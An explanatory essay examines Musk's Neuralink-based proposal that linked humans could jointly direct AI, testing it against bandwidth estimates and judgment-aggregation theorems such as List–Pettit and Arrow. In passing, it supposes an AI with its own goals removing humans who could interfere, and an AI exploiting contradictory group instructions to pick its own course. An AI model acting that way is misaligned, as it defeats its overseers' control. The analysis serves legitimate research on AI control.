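# Can a population of augmented humans act as one agent that controls AI?

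## The proposal that linked humans could jointly control AI

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain into a computer, and some designs also write signals back. Engineers build these devices mainly for people with paralysis or lost senses, and their abilities today are modest. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who uses it to move a cursor by thought. Some people hope that future devices will link users closely enough to an AI system to make them augmented humans, people who use technology to extend their thinking or communication. Proponents argue that if billions of people had such a link, they could decide together what AI does, and AI would stay safe because humanity as a whole would control it.

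Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, is the best-known advocate of this idea. He put it forward in interviews and at a company event, usually in a sentence or two, so anyone testing it first has to work out what it claims.

### What Musk proposed

The longest account is *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay on Wait But Why for which the blogger Tim Urban interviewed Musk in 2017. Musk expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, and he worried that a small group of people might monopolize its power or that the AI itself might go rogue. He proposed tying AI to human will, "particularly the sum of a large number of humans", so that it would produce outcomes those humans want "because it would be a function of their will". Everyone who wanted an AI extension of themselves could have one, and the world would hold "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively,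 make decisions about the future".

A year later, in a television interview excerpted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he described the aim differently. Neuralink was meant to bring about a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize intelligence in purely digital form.

Musk gave the most sweeping version of the proposal at a Neuralink event in August 2020. When a moderator asked the staff on stage what they most hoped the device would do, his colleagues mentioned sight for the blind, telepathy and the control of pain. Musk wanted a symbiosis with AI that would leave the future of the world "controlled by the combined will of the people of Earth", or "the sum of our collective will". The full answer appears in a transcript that Aviv (2022), in *The Neural Link*, edited with some admitted artistic liberty, but MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s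 Neuralink is neuroscience theater* (2020) quoted the "combined will" phrase almost word for word at the time. The magazine's reporter added that Musk had not explained how brain implants would achieve this.

By 2024 Musk was more careful. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety, he said that it might help but that he would not call it a panacea (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast). He did claim that people could better align "collective human will" with AI if they could put out information much faster than they do now.

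### Two proposals in one

These remarks contain two proposals. In the single-agent version, the wills of the whole population combine into one will that directs AI. In the mutual-check version, many separate people each have powerful AI and restrain one another, which requires no common will.

The "combined will" of 2020 is clearly the single-agent version. The 2018 remark on monopoly fits the mutual-check version, because breaking a monopoly requires many owners, who need not agree about anything. An analogy Musk gave Urban also fits the mutual-check version. He said that all is well if everyone comes from Krypton, Superman's home planet, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality is a problem.

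Musk moved between the two without remarking on it, sometimes within a few minutes. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), he argued for spreading AI widely, because a dictator or an intelligence agency might steal advanced AI if a single company or small set of people controlled it. He was speaking to Sam Altman, who then led the startup investor YC Group and had recently founded OpenAI with Musk and others. Shortly afterwards, Musk said that widespread merging with AI would also solve the control problem "because we are the AI, collectively", which treats the many owners as a single "we".

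Urban did the same in his own voice. He explained the safety of a merged population by "checks and balances" among millions of people, and thought humanity less likely to lose control of AI that was "so widely distributed and varied in its goals". A few paragraphs later he quoted the line about symbiotes making decisions collectively. But variety of goals helps only the mutual-check version, and is the main difficulty for the single-agent version, which has to turn those goals into one.

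The single-agent version makes the stronger claim of the two. It rests on four premises:

1. Each person directs their own AI, and the AI does not direct the person.
2. The wills of many people combine into one will.
3. The combined will is consistent enough to direct AI: it does not demand a thing and forbid it, or reverse itself from one question to the next.
4. Nobody owns the combining step. No government, company or faction controls the procedure that turns many wills into one, and neither does the interface operator, meaning whoever builds, updates and runs the hardware and software that carry people's signals and votes.

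Musk's arguments about the speed of the link support only the claim that people would direct their own AI. The evidence from voting theory, philosophy, experiments and real institutions is mostly about whether people's wills combine, whether the combined will is consistent, and who controls the procedure for combining them.

The word "function" in the 2017 sentence leaves all of that unspecified. A function of people's wills is any rule that takes those wills and gives one result. A rule that copies one person's will and ignores everyone else's qualifies, and so does a plain average. If three friends want to eat at six, seven and eleven, the average is eight o'clock, which none of them asked for. AI could therefore be a function of billions of wills and, depending on the function, still do things that hardly anyone wants.

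### Whether each person would direct their own AI

Musk's argument that people could direct their own AI depends on bandwidth, the amount of information that a link carries per second. People put out information slowly, for example by typing on a phone with two thumbs. Musk told Urban that over such a slow link, a person would be only weakly integrated with AI, and the AI would "go by itself". An AI that runs separately from people, and is vastly more intelligent than they are, may pursue goals contrary to their interests. Musk thought that with a fast enough link, the AI would become part of the person.

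Musk modelled this on the brain. The cortex, which does the thinking and planning, is much cleverer than the limbic system, a group of older structures involved in emotion and appetite. Yet the cortex, as he described it to Fridman, spends much of its effort on making the limbic system happy. A digital "tertiary layer" might serve both, and phones and laptops already form a slow version of it. In this partnership, humans would be a "source of will" and the machine would supply the intelligence.

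Musk also told Fridman that a person's output, averaged over a whole day, is less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. He said an AI might communicate at terabits per second, about a trillion times faster, and that for such an AI a conversation with a human would be "like talking to a tree". His calculation treats a token as one bit when it usually carries several, but correcting this would barely change the comparison. He guessed that implants could raise human output a thousand times, maybe a million, maybe more.

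Even if we grant the full six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, the machine is still about a million times faster than the person who is supposed to direct it. Urban had raised this worry in 2017, when he said that even an interface to the whole brain would leave a vast difference between human and computer thinking speeds. Musk agreed and said more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but he called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

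That is a fair reason to prefer a faster link to a slower one, but the premise needs a link good enough to keep the human half in charge, and that standard rises as the machine half improves. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav argues that if an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage is gone once the AI is twice as capable. niplav disclaims expertise in both neuroscience and AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

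The connection to the brain is probably not what limits speed, either. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of human behavior by Zheng and Meister, estimates that people produce about 10 bits per second of information that affects a task's outcome, whatever the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) concludes from this that an implant with more channels can carry a person's choices more reliably, but the person may not form those choices any faster. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink with an enormous number of channels might be about as fast as making a phone call.

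Other researchers dispute the exact figure. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), speech alone carries about 39 bits per second, a rate that is similar across 17 languages because speakers of faster languages convey less information per syllable. Even so, step-by-step human thought runs at only tens of bits per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies and ordinary tools, so they can't show what a new kind of channel would do. But a millionfold increase would require the brain to produce a million times more finished thought than people now express, and nothing in these measurements suggests that it does.

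Slow communication between humans and machines would not by itself refute the premise. People often direct faster and better-informed agents while telling them very little. For example, a patient signs a consent form, and a surgeon then does hours of work that the patient could not follow. This works because the surgeon already intends to help the patient and explains the choice honestly. Whether humans can direct the machine half therefore depends much more on what it is trying to do than on how fast they can communicate with it.

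The comparison with the brain gives little reassurance here. niplav calls it leaky because the relationship between the limbic system and the cortex is unlike that between a human and a more intelligent optimizer with different goals. The cortex has no project of its own that would go better without the limbic system, whereas an AI with its own goals might have a reason to get rid of a human who could interfere with them.

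niplav also complains that nobody has said clearly what "merging" means, and goes through some possibilities. A person could rate the outcomes that an AI proposes, and the AI would look for ways to reach the best-rated ones. People could take over the part of the system that makes long-term plans, leaving short-term planning to the machine. Or a person could simply have the power to override what the AI decides. Most such arrangements come down to faster interaction between a human and a computer, and a person at a keyboard can probably do everything in them already, only more slowly. If no kind of interaction yet makes an AI safe, doing it faster will not help much. (niplav still ended up somewhat more favorable to the technology than before, having also collected ways in which it might sharpen human thinking or help people inspect the workings of AI.)

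Competition is another problem for the proposal. A 2017 article in The Conversation, written in response to Musk, raised the concern that humans might be useful in brain-machine systems at first, but that there would be less reason to include them as the machines improved. niplav likewise expects that once AI passes human ability in most of what a task requires, the human will become the bottleneck, and AI working alone may outcompete the pair. Across a whole population, careful people might each keep control of their own AI and steadily lose ground to people who let theirs act freely.

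Musk, the best-known advocate of joint human control, no longer expects humans to stay in charge. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Patel, in *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, that humans might one day make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence and that he found it difficult to imagine them controlling AI then. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, he said, it would be "foolish to assume that there’s any way to maintain control". He now puts his hope in the values of AI, above all in a curiosity about the universe that would make humanity worth keeping. He said much the same to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of their conversation, and compared the future position of humans to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Like his remarks of 2017, these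 are one man's forecasts and don't prove what is or isn't possible.

An AI whose goals truly matched its human's could take direction over a slow link, so the premise may still come true. The person would then stay in charge because of the AI's goals, and the implant would only make giving direction more convenient.

### The parts of a group decision

Even if this problem were solved and every person on Earth had an AI that faithfully did what they wanted, there would still be billions of separate wills. For the population to act as one agent, somebody would have to decide which questions it answers and how to combine the answers. Theorists of group decisions have names for the parts of this process, and an example of three people sharing a flat can illustrate them.

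The flatmates are thinking of getting a dog. They agree that they should get one if they can afford it and somebody is home during the day, and that otherwise they should not. They now have three yes-or-no questions to answer: whether they can afford a dog, whether somebody is home during the day, and whether to get the dog. A set of connected questions on which a group must form judgments is called an agenda. The questions are connected because the answers to some limit the answers to others. A flatmate who says yes to the first two questions and no to the third is breaking the agreement.

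A judgment set is a person's or group's answers to all the questions on the agenda. If one of the three thinks that they have the money but that the flat is empty all day, and concludes that they should not get a dog, her judgment set is yes, no, no.

An aggregation rule turns the members' judgment sets into one judgment set for the group. For example, the flatmates could take a majority vote on each question, or let whoever signed the lease answer them all. Brain interfaces would let three people, or eight billion, share their answers faster and perhaps in more detail, but someone would still have to choose the agenda and the rule.

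A group agent is a group that has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. For example, three flatmates who decide that they want a dog and can afford one act like a single agent if they save for it every month and turn down a cheaper flat that forbids pets. Even if each flatmate is sensible, the household fails to act like a single agent if it buys the dog on Monday and signs the lease on the cheaper flat on Tuesday, with a different majority behind each decision.

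## Why consistent individuals can make an inconsistent group

Like the flatmates with their dog and their lease, a group can contradict itself even when every member's answers fit together.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo have to decide whether to release a new AI system. Their agenda has three statements, and they must say yes or no to each:

- p: the system is safe enough;
- q: its benefits justify a release;
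- r: the group should release it.

All three agree that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. Ana thinks the system is both safe and useful, so she wants to release it. Ben thinks it is safe but not useful enough. Cleo thinks it is useful but does not trust its safety.

| | p: safe enough | q: benefits justify release | r: release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
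| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the group takes a majority vote on each statement, it finds that the system is safe enough and that the benefits justify a release, but it refuses to release it. That breaks the agreement all three members accept, though none of them has made a logical mistake. Ana and Ben form the majority for p, and Ana and Cleo form the majority for q. Only Ana belongs to both majorities, so only she accepts r.

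### A puzzle about courts

The puzzle comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who in 1986 described a court of three judges hearing a breach-of-contract case. The defendant is liable if the contract forbade an action and the defendant took it anyway. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract forbade the action, and the third accepts only that the defendant took it. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each point separately and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a review of the field, that a writer named Vacca had published a similar example in 1921.

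Kornhauser and Sager were interested in the choice between those two ways of voting. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) extends the problem beyond courts and legal doctrine to any group that votes separately on connected questions, since any such group can contradict itself.

A group can accept every reason for a conclusion by majority vote and still unanimously reject the conclusion. In one hypothetical case, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these points and accepts the other two. Each point therefore has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice.

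The questions can also come up at different times. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions constrain the answer. A population that directed AI for decades would build up a long record of such decisions, and any new vote could clash with some of them.

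### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule, whether majority voting or another, can satisfy all of the following conditions if the agenda contains two separate statements and a third that holds exactly when both of them do.

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every combination of judgment sets that the members might hold. Each member has to answer every question without self-contradiction, but the members may disagree with one another in any way at all.
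- Anonymity: if two members swap their judgment sets, the group's judgment set stays the same. Nobody's answers count for more because of who gave them.
- Systematicity: this combines two demands. Independence means that the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question. Neutrality means that the same standard of support applies to every statement. If two supporters are enough for the group to accept p, then two are enough for q, for r, and for the denial of any of them.
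- Collective rationality: the group must answer every question on the agenda and never contradict itself. List and Pettit divide this into completeness (for each statement, the group accepts either the statement or its denial), consistency (it never accepts both) and deductive closure (it accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts).

Majority voting meets all of these conditions except collective rationality, and so do a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and a rule that favours minorities. Universal domain and anonymity are hard to object to in a plan to put all of humanity in charge, because people disagree about a great deal and the plan is meant to count everyone. List and Pettit admit that systematicity is more controversial, and most ways round the theorem give up part of it.

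The release example is enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. Ana and Ben support p, Ana and Cleo support q, and Ben and Cleo support the denial of r ("don't release"), so each statement has exactly two supporters. By anonymity, it doesn't matter which two people support a statement, and by systematicity, it doesn't matter what the statement is about. The group must therefore accept all three statements or none.

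If two supporters are enough, the group accepts p, q and "don't release". But r follows from p and q, so the group is also committed to "release" and contradicts itself.

Now suppose that two supporters are not enough. The group can't accept p, so by completeness it must accept the denial of p, which only Cleo supports. For the same reason, it must accept the denial of q, which only Ben supports, and r, which only Ana supports. The group then wants to release a system that it considers unsafe and not worth releasing. This is also a contradiction, and there are no other cases.

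The proof extends from three people to larger groups, including one of eight billion. To get from three people to five, we can add one person who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything. This gives one more supporter to each of p, q and "don't release", so those statements still have equal support and the same argument applies. Adding more pairs gets us to any larger odd number. In a group with an even number of people, if exactly half support "release", the group must treat "release" and "don't release" alike, accepting both or neither.

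The theorem means that for any rule of this kind, some pattern of sensible individual answers will make the group contradict itself. This need not happen often.

Giving some people more votes than others does little to help. According to List's review, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that if we drop anonymity, which would allow unequal votes, and keep the other conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group always copies the judgment set of one fixed person.

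### Which agendas cause the trouble

A group that votes on a single yes-or-no question can't contradict itself, and neither can a group that votes on a hundred unrelated questions. A group can contradict itself when the questions are connected in a particular way, which theorists have identified.

Majority voting can produce a contradiction when the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more statements. The statements in such a set can't all be true together, but they could be if any one were removed. In the release example, p, q and "don't release" form such a set. Theorists call agendas that contain a set of this size non-simple. On simpler agendas, majority voting doesn't produce contradictions.

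The number three matters because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If majorities accepted two contradictory statements, that member would have accepted both, and we have assumed that no member does this. But three majorities may have no member in common, as with the three workers, none of whom accepted all three reasons for giving up the pay rise.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved that on any non-simple agenda, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, systematicity and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that extra support for a statement never causes the group to drop it. Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2007 that this condition can be dropped if the agenda also contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its statements. The release agenda contains such a set, because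 negating p and q gives "not safe, not worth it, don't release", which is consistent. Dropping monotonicity allows one further type of rule, the inverse dictatorship, in which the group always accepts the opposite of one fixed person's view.

All these results assume systematicity, which among other things requires the group to apply the same standard to every statement. But a group might reasonably want stronger support for "this is safe" than for "this is not safe". If we require only independence, and add that the group must accept any judgment set that all its members share, then whether non-dictatorial rules exist depends on how the questions are logically connected. On some agendas, we can get from any statement to any other by a chain of inferences, where each step may use other statements on the agenda as extra premises. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman proved that dictatorships are again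 the only rules left if an agenda has both this property and the even-number property, and that other rules are possible if it lacks either one.

The release agenda does allow another rule, under which a single objector is enough to reject any statement. This rule is possible because, although we can infer "not safe" from "don't release" if we already know that the benefits are sufficient, no chain of inferences leads from the denials back to p, q or r. Under this rule, Ana, Ben and Cleo would reject p, q and r, which is consistent. Among billions of people, though, nearly every statement would have at least one objector, so the group would hardly ever approve anything.

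Any decision that depends on two separate considerations can produce an agenda that causes trouble. Asking what must or may be the case, instead of what is the case, does not help, because Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, found that the impossibility can return on agendas made up entirely of such questions.

### Estimates instead of yes and no

An advanced brain-computer interface might let people send estimates, such as how likely an accident is or how much money a project deserves, instead of only a yes or a no. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, investigated whether these richer answers solve the problem.

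In one hypothetical example, three experts forecast a country's economy. Each estimates output per worker, the number of workers, and gross domestic product (GDP), and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
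| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

In every expert's row, workers multiplied by output per worker equals GDP. But if the panel adopts the median (middle) estimate in each column, multiplying its figures for workers and output per worker gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while its own figure for GDP is 2,900 billion. Averages are inconsistent too. Multiplying the average estimates for workers and output per worker gives 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

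Dietrich and List proved that this is a general problem. Whenever an agenda has connections among three or more questions that don't reduce to connections between pairs, no aggregation rule can satisfy six conditions together. Universal domain, anonymity and independence carry over from the yes-or-no case, and collective rationality now requires the group's estimates to respect the agreed connections. The remaining two are new:

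- Pairwise neutrality: suppose that the group splits into two camps, each united behind its own complete set of estimates, and one camp gets its way. It must also get its way if the two camps trade estimates.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches to the group's own set of estimates, the group's estimates do not change.

Familiar rules each break at least one condition. The median breaks collective rationality, as in the example. Averaging does too, and it also breaks reinforcement monotonicity. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone who said 10 switches to 15. Members may also disagree about how the quantities are connected, which Dietrich and List allow for by adding the connection to the agenda as another question.

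They think that independence and reinforcement monotonicity are the easiest of the six conditions to doubt. It is odd, for instance, that a group's estimate of GDP should ignore what its members believe about the number of workers. They want these two conditions mainly because rules without them can let members gain by misreporting what they think.

Probabilities are a partial exception. List's review points out that if each person's probabilities for a set of statements are coherent, their average is coherent too. An interface that could read people's degrees of confidence might therefore help, as long as nobody has to turn the averages into yes-or-no judgments. Suppose the group's average confidence is 60 percent in p, 60 percent in q and 36 percent in r, the claim that both are true. Those numbers are coherent, but if the group accepts whatever it thinks more likely than not, it accepts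 p and q and rejects r, as before.

### Goals that go round in circles

So far the members have disagreed about what is true or justified. A group that directs AI also needs goals, and its goals can be inconsistent in much the same way.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo control an AI that can work on medicine, energy or space travel. Ana ranks medicine first, then energy, then space. Ben ranks space first, then medicine, then energy. Cleo ranks energy first, then space, then medicine. Ana and Ben prefer medicine to energy, and Ana and Cleo prefer energy to space. A consistent group would then prefer medicine to space, but Ben and Cleo prefer space to medicine. The group's majority preferences form a cycle, although each member has a clear ranking. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

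We can write each ranking as a set of judgments:

| | Medicine beats energy | Energy beats space | Medicine beats space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The yeses and noes are the same as in the release example. In a second paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit used this translation to compare their theorem with the most famous result about combining preferences, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

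Arrow's theorem states that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can satisfy all five conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The rule must accept every combination of rankings. It must produce a complete ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. And there must be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

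List and Pettit found that neither theorem simply follows from the other. Arrow excludes only dictators, whereas their theorem requires equal weight for everyone. Arrow also requires independence but not the same standard on every question. However, he needs the condition about unanimous preferences, which their theorem does not. Later work connected the two results. An agenda of pairwise rankings over three or more options has all the connections that Dokow and Holzman's theorem requires, and on that agenda their theorem is Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. So the rule that worked in the release example, in which one objector can block anything, fails here. Rejecting "medicine beats energy" means accepting "energy beats medicine", so if Ana and Cleo each objected to the other's view, the group would have to accept both.

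A cycle would be a serious problem for an AI that takes its instructions from the group. Suppose the AI is working on medicine. Two of the three members would rather have it work on space, so they tell it to switch. Then two of them would rather have it work on energy, and after that two would rather go back to medicine. If switching uses up time or resources, the group loses some with every switch and still ends up where it began. Faster communication makes this worse. An electorate that votes every four years takes twelve years to complete the cycle, but one that votes through implants every minute takes three minutes.

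An AI that receives contradictory judgments is in a similar position. If Ana, Ben and Cleo tell it that the system is safe, that the benefits justify a release, that these two points settle the matter, and that it must not release the system, it has to disregard one of their judgments. It could find support in the group's answers for whichever course it favoured. The AI, or whoever programmed it to handle such cases, would then be making the choice, which is what the single-agent version of the proposal was supposed to prevent.

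### What augmentation would change

Greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem. The theorem already assumes members who have an opinion on every question, never contradict themselves and see everything that follows from what they believe. No real person is like that, but List and Pettit remark that the assumption makes their result stronger, because if even ideal members can form an inconsistent group, so can ordinary ones. An augmented human who reasoned perfectly would fit the theorem's description of a member. Speed doesn't help either, since the proof uses only people's answers, not how quickly they give them.

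Even partial agreement can help. Suppose Cleo comes to share Ben's doubts about the benefits and now answers no to all three statements. We can then line the members up from Ana, who accepts everything, through Ben, who accepts only p, to Cleo. For each statement, the people who accept it all stand on one side of the people who reject it. List calls this pattern unidimensional alignment. When an odd number of people line up this way, the majority on every question includes the person in the middle, so the group adopts that person's judgment set and is consistent if that person is. Here the group adopts Ben's answers, so it judges that the system is safe enough but that the benefits don't justify a release, and it doesn't release the system.

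Even less agreement is sometimes enough. On the release agenda, majority voting is consistent if nobody holds Ben's original position, that the system is safe but the benefits are too small. More generally, majority voting is consistent exactly when at least one statement in each minimally inconsistent set fails to win a majority.

Pairwise majority voting produces no cycle if the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives tax rates as an example. A libertarian and a socialist want very different rates, but each prefers rates closer to their own ideal. Some political theorists hope that discussion can give people preferences that fit this pattern by getting them to see an issue in terms of the same trade-off. Measurements before and after organized public discussions are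 consistent with that idea, although the encyclopedia says it needs more empirical work.

Brain interfaces that helped people understand one another might produce more alignment of this sort. But they would have to produce it on every set of connected questions that the population put to AI, and List expects less of it in large and diverse electorates than in panels of experts. People who understand each other perfectly may still want different things. Whether a system's benefits justify its release depends on what people value as well as on the facts, and more intelligent people would not necessarily value the same things.

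### How often large groups would contradict themselves

A population might be able to tolerate the awkward patterns of answers if they were very rare. Christian List calculated their probability in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), later published as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). He used an agenda just like the release example, on which a consistent person can hold only four judgment sets: Ana's, Ben's, Cleo's or no to everything. Each member holds one of these with a given probability, independently of the others. The table shows some of his results for the chance that majority voting produces a contradiction.

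| Chance that a member answers like Ana / Ben / Cleo / no to all | 3 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 10% | 34% | 61% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11% | 71% | over 99% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 58% | 78% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 42% | 22% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 16% | under 1% |

In a group of three, the chance of a contradiction is about one in ten whichever row we choose, but in a large group, small differences between the rows become decisive. List proved that as the group grows, the chance of a contradiction approaches certainty if each member is more likely than not to accept p, and likewise q, but less likely than not to accept both. If any of these inequalities is reversed, the chance approaches zero. This is because in a large group, the share of members who hold each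 opinion comes very close to the probability that any one member holds it. With eight billion members, a contradiction would be practically certain if each had a 49 percent chance of answering like Ana, and practically impossible if that chance were 51 percent. So we can't count on a large population to prevent contradictions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of people and options increase. But real opinions aren't spread so evenly, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer.

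Intelligence does matter in one part of List's work. Suppose that p and q are matters of fact, that both are true, and that each member has the same chance of being right about each of them. The theory then predicts that a large group will almost certainly contradict itself if that chance is between 50 percent and about 71 percent, and almost certainly won't if it is higher. The threshold is the square root of one half. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time about p and, separately, 60 percent of the time about q is right about both only 36 percent of the time, so most members reject r even though most accept p and most accept q. (If p or q is false, a large group of such members will reject it, and the contradiction does not arise.)

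Augmentation that made people more accurate could therefore make a contradiction less likely, at least on questions of fact. But the accuracy required rises with the number of facts a decision depends on. If a release depended on ten separate facts instead of two, by the same calculation members would have to be right about each one more than 93 percent of the time.

Dietrich and List reached a compatible result for numerical estimates. If each member is less than 50% likely to guess too high and less than 50% likely to guess too low on every question, including the derived ones, then the median of a large enough group is almost certain to be correct on all of them. Correct answers are consistent with each other, so the group's estimates are almost certain to be consistent too. The result also requires the members' errors to be statistically independent given the true answers, and Dietrich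 and List call their assumptions very unrealistic. People talk to each other and rely on the same evidence, which sometimes misleads nearly everyone.

Linking everyone to AI could make people's errors much less independent, especially if most people used the same few models. Suppose billions of people asked one model about p, q and r and accepted its answers. If the model was consistent, their answers would agree and the group would not contradict itself. But the group would be no more likely to be right than the model, and its consistent will would have come from the AI it was meant to direct.

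## Voting rules that restore consistency, and what each gives up

The List–Pettit theorem excludes only voting rules that satisfy all of its conditions, so a group can be consistent if it gives one of them up. In the earlier example, the choice of which condition to give up can determine whether the group releases the AI system. Ana accepts all three statements, Ben accepts only that the system is safe enough (p), and Cleo accepts only that its benefits justify a release (q). The table shows what the group would conclude under several rules.

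| Rule | p: safe enough | q: benefits justify release | r: release it | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana decides everything | yes | yes | yes | anonymity |
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | independence |
| Conclusion-based | no judgment | no judgment | no | completeness |
| Vote on r, then p, then q | yes | no | no | independence |
| Vote on r, then q, then p | no | yes | no | independence |
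| Closest consistent judgment set | tie | tie | tie | independence |
| More than two thirds on each question | no judgment | no judgment | no judgment | completeness |

Dropping anonymity is simple but defeats the purpose. If Ana decides everything, the group is as consistent as she is, but Ben's and Cleo's votes have no effect.

### Letting one answer affect another

List considers independence the most promising condition to relax. Without it, a group can derive its answers to some questions from its answers to others.

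Under a premise-based rule, the group votes on p and q and derives r by logic. Ana, Ben and Cleo accept both premises as a group, so they release the system. Nobody votes on r, so the two-to-one majority against release has no effect. The group can't contradict itself under this rule if the premises are logically independent, meaning that every combination of answers to them is possible.

Under a conclusion-based rule, the group votes only on r and doesn't release the system. The group then has no view on whether the system is safe or useful. An AI working for the group would have an instruction not to release this system, but no guidance on whether to make the next version safer or more useful.

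A sequential priority rule takes the questions in a fixed order. The group adopts the majority's answer to each question unless its earlier answers imply a different one. If the group starts with r, it decides against a release. If p comes next, it accepts p, since a system can be safe and still not worth releasing. It then has to reject q, because p and q together would commit it to a release. It concludes that the benefits are too small, although Ana and Cleo both think they are large enough. If q had come second, the group would have had to reject p instead.

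The three questions have six possible orders. Two of them lead to Ana's judgment set, two to Ben's and two to Cleo's, so whoever sets the order can pick the member whose opinions become the group's. A particular order is sometimes justified. For example, List suggests that constitutional questions may deserve priority over questions of ordinary law.

A distance-based rule gives every question equal weight. As a compromise, the group adopts the consistent judgment set with the fewest disagreements, counted across all members and questions. Ana's set has four, because it differs from Ben's on two questions and from Cleo's on two. Ben's set and Cleo's set also have four each, and the only other consistent set, no to everything, has five. The result is a three-way tie, so whatever breaks the tie also decides about the release.

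A population of billions would rarely tie exactly, but if it were split almost evenly into these three camps, a few people could decide all three answers. The result also depends on how disagreements are counted. If disagreements about r counted double, Ana's set would score six and the other two would score five, so the group would not release the system.

Choosing the premises can be as difficult as choosing an order. If the three forecasters in the earlier example treat output per worker and the number of workers as premises and take the median of each, GDP is 2,756 billion euros. If they treat GDP and the number of workers as premises, GDP is 2,900 billion, and output per worker rises from 106,000 euros to about 111,500. Dietrich and List recommend this approach where some quantities clearly depend on others, but warn that there may be no such division in a complex system like the economy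 or the climate. Questions about AI often lack a clear division too. "Safe enough" is a premise when a group decides whether to release a system, but it is also a conclusion that depends on other questions, such as how the system behaved in tests and who will use it.

A group could instead keep independence and drop only neutrality, the requirement that every statement meet the same standard. The single-objector rule from the previous section does this. According to List, dropping neutrality alone is generally not enough when the questions are more tightly connected.

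### Leaving questions open

Groups can also avoid contradictions by answering fewer questions. Under a supermajority rule, the group accepts a statement only if its support passes a high threshold. By List's formula, consistency is guaranteed if support must exceed (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of statements in the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. On the release agenda, k is three, so a statement needs more than two thirds support.

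This works because any three camps that each contain more than two thirds of the members share at least one member. Each camp leaves out less than a third of the group, so the three camps together leave out less than the whole group, and someone must belong to all three. If the group accepted p, q and "don't release", at least one member would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does.

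In the example, p, q and "don't release" each have exactly two thirds of the votes, which is not enough, and their denials each have one third. So the group has no judgment on any of the three. This can matter a great deal when an AI is already running, because a group with no judgment on whether to stop it will leave it running.

Even when the group reaches some judgments, it may fail to draw the conclusion that follows from them. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 answer like Ana, 30 like Ben and 30 like Cleo. Then 70 people accept that the system is safe enough (p) and 70 accept that the benefits justify a release (q), so both propositions pass the threshold. But only 40 people want a release (r) and 60 oppose it. Neither side reaches the threshold, so the group has no judgment on whether to release the system.

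The threshold also rises with the number of premises. A release that required ten premises would involve a minimally inconsistent set of eleven statements, and the group would need more than 10/11 of the votes, about 91 percent, to accept any one statement.

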